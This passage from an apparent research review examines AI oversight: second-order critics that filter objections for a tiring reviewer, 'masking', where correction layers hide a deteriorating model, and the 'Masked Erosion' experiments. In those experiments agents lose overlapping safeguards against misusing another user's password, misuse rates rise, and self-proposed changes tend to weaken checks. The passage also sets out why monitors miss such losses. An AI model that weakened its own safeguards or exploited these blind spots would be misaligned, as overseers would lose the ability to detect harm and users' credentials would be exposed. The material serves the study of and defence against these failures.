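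A second-order critic can therefore be useful without finding any new flaws. Suppose a C1 critic raises 100 objections in random order, 20 of them valid, and the person tires after 25 reviews. On average, the person would recognise about 11 of the valid ones. If a C2 critic first discards 70 of the 80 false objections and mistakenly discards 2 valid ones, the person has only 28 to review and should recognise nearly all of the remaining 18 valid ones. The C2 could discard as many as eight valid objections and the person would still recognise slightly more than without it. But a C2 that adds its own disputes to the queue instead of shortening it could make the person miss more valid objections.

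Turan takes the idea of a tiring reviewer from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which uses a different curve. In one of its examples, accuracy rises from 80 to 95 percent as the reviewer warms up, then declines towards 50 percent. The paper cites psychological research showing that people become less accurate during long, repetitive tasks, but its reviewers, like Turan's, are simulated. The existence of fatigue is well supported, but when and how quickly someone judging AI critiques would tire is still a guess. Turan proposes measuring this with real reviewers.

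### Corrections that hide a weak layer

When one layer corrects another's mistakes, the finished work can look good even as the layer underneath gets worse. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) calls this masking. Suppose a model's work is right two thirds of the time and a corrector fixes 70 percent of its mistakes. The corrected work is then right 90 percent of the time, and someone who sees only that work would think the model is 1.35 times as reliable as it is.

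In a chain, each layer works from the corrected output of the one before. Suppose every layer would be right two thirds of the time if its input were perfect, and each has a corrector that fixes 70 percent of the mistakes, wherever they came from. If the first layer deteriorates until it is right only half the time, Azevedo's equations give these results:

| Share of work that is right | First layer before correction | First layer after correction | Second layer after correction | Third layer after correction |
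|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal first layer | 66.7% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| Weakened first layer | 50.0% | 85.0% | 87.0% | 87.4% |

A fall of almost 17 points in the first layer changes the final result by 0.2 points, so a supervisor who watches only the end of the chain would hardly notice the fall. If the correctors failed, the weakness would become visible, because the three layers alone would deliver correct work 22 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent in the normal case.

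In Azevedo's simulation of five layers, the ratio of corrected to uncorrected quality rose from 1.77 at the first layer to 2.20 at the last. The simulation closely matches the equations, but this only checks the calculation, since both assume that the correctors catch a fixed share of mistakes, the layers fail independently and no model adapts to the corrector. If a later corrector had the same blind spots as an earlier one, it would catch fewer of the mistakes that reach it, and more of the first layer's weakness would get through to the final result. The supervisor might not recognise it there. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) points out that quality figures a system calculates using its own verifier can't show what that verifier misses.

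In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) found masking in experiments with real language models. They studied AI agents whose instructions change over time, where each change is kept only if the agent then does well enough on a batch of test tasks. In one setting, the agent's notes contained another user's password, and four overlapping safeguards in the instructions prohibited using it. In most runs, they proposed deleting one safeguard at a time and recorded whether the acceptance rule allowed each deletion.

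A deletion caused new harm in 1.6 percent of trials when the remaining safeguards were still sufficient, and in 42.2 percent when they weren't. A batch with four password tasks would reveal a problem with the first kind of deletion only about 6 percent of the time, so the agent could lose its spare protection without anyone noticing. In one run, the acceptance rule checked every password task in its batch and still allowed three deletions. The agent then misused passwords in 2.5 percent of trials with the original model and in 57.5 percent with a weaker model given the same instructions.

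More testing sometimes made the loss worse. In a second setting, one safeguard slightly reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. An acceptance rule that required a statistically significant improvement kept all six agents protected when it used 20 tasks per decision, but none when it used 40. The larger batch made the small benefit of removing the safeguard easier to detect, and the rule did not count protection that the agent might need later.

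These results come from two artificial settings, and the researchers chose most of the deletions. When a model proposed the changes itself, it usually weakened a check instead of deleting it. But the experiments show that masking can occur without Azevedo's equations or fixed catch rates. The researchers also tested a way to expose masking by removing each safeguard in turn and accepting a change only if the agent stayed safe every time, and this preserved the overlapping protection. A supervisor could test levels of critique in the same way, by switching off the C2 and measuring how many errors the C1 catches without it.
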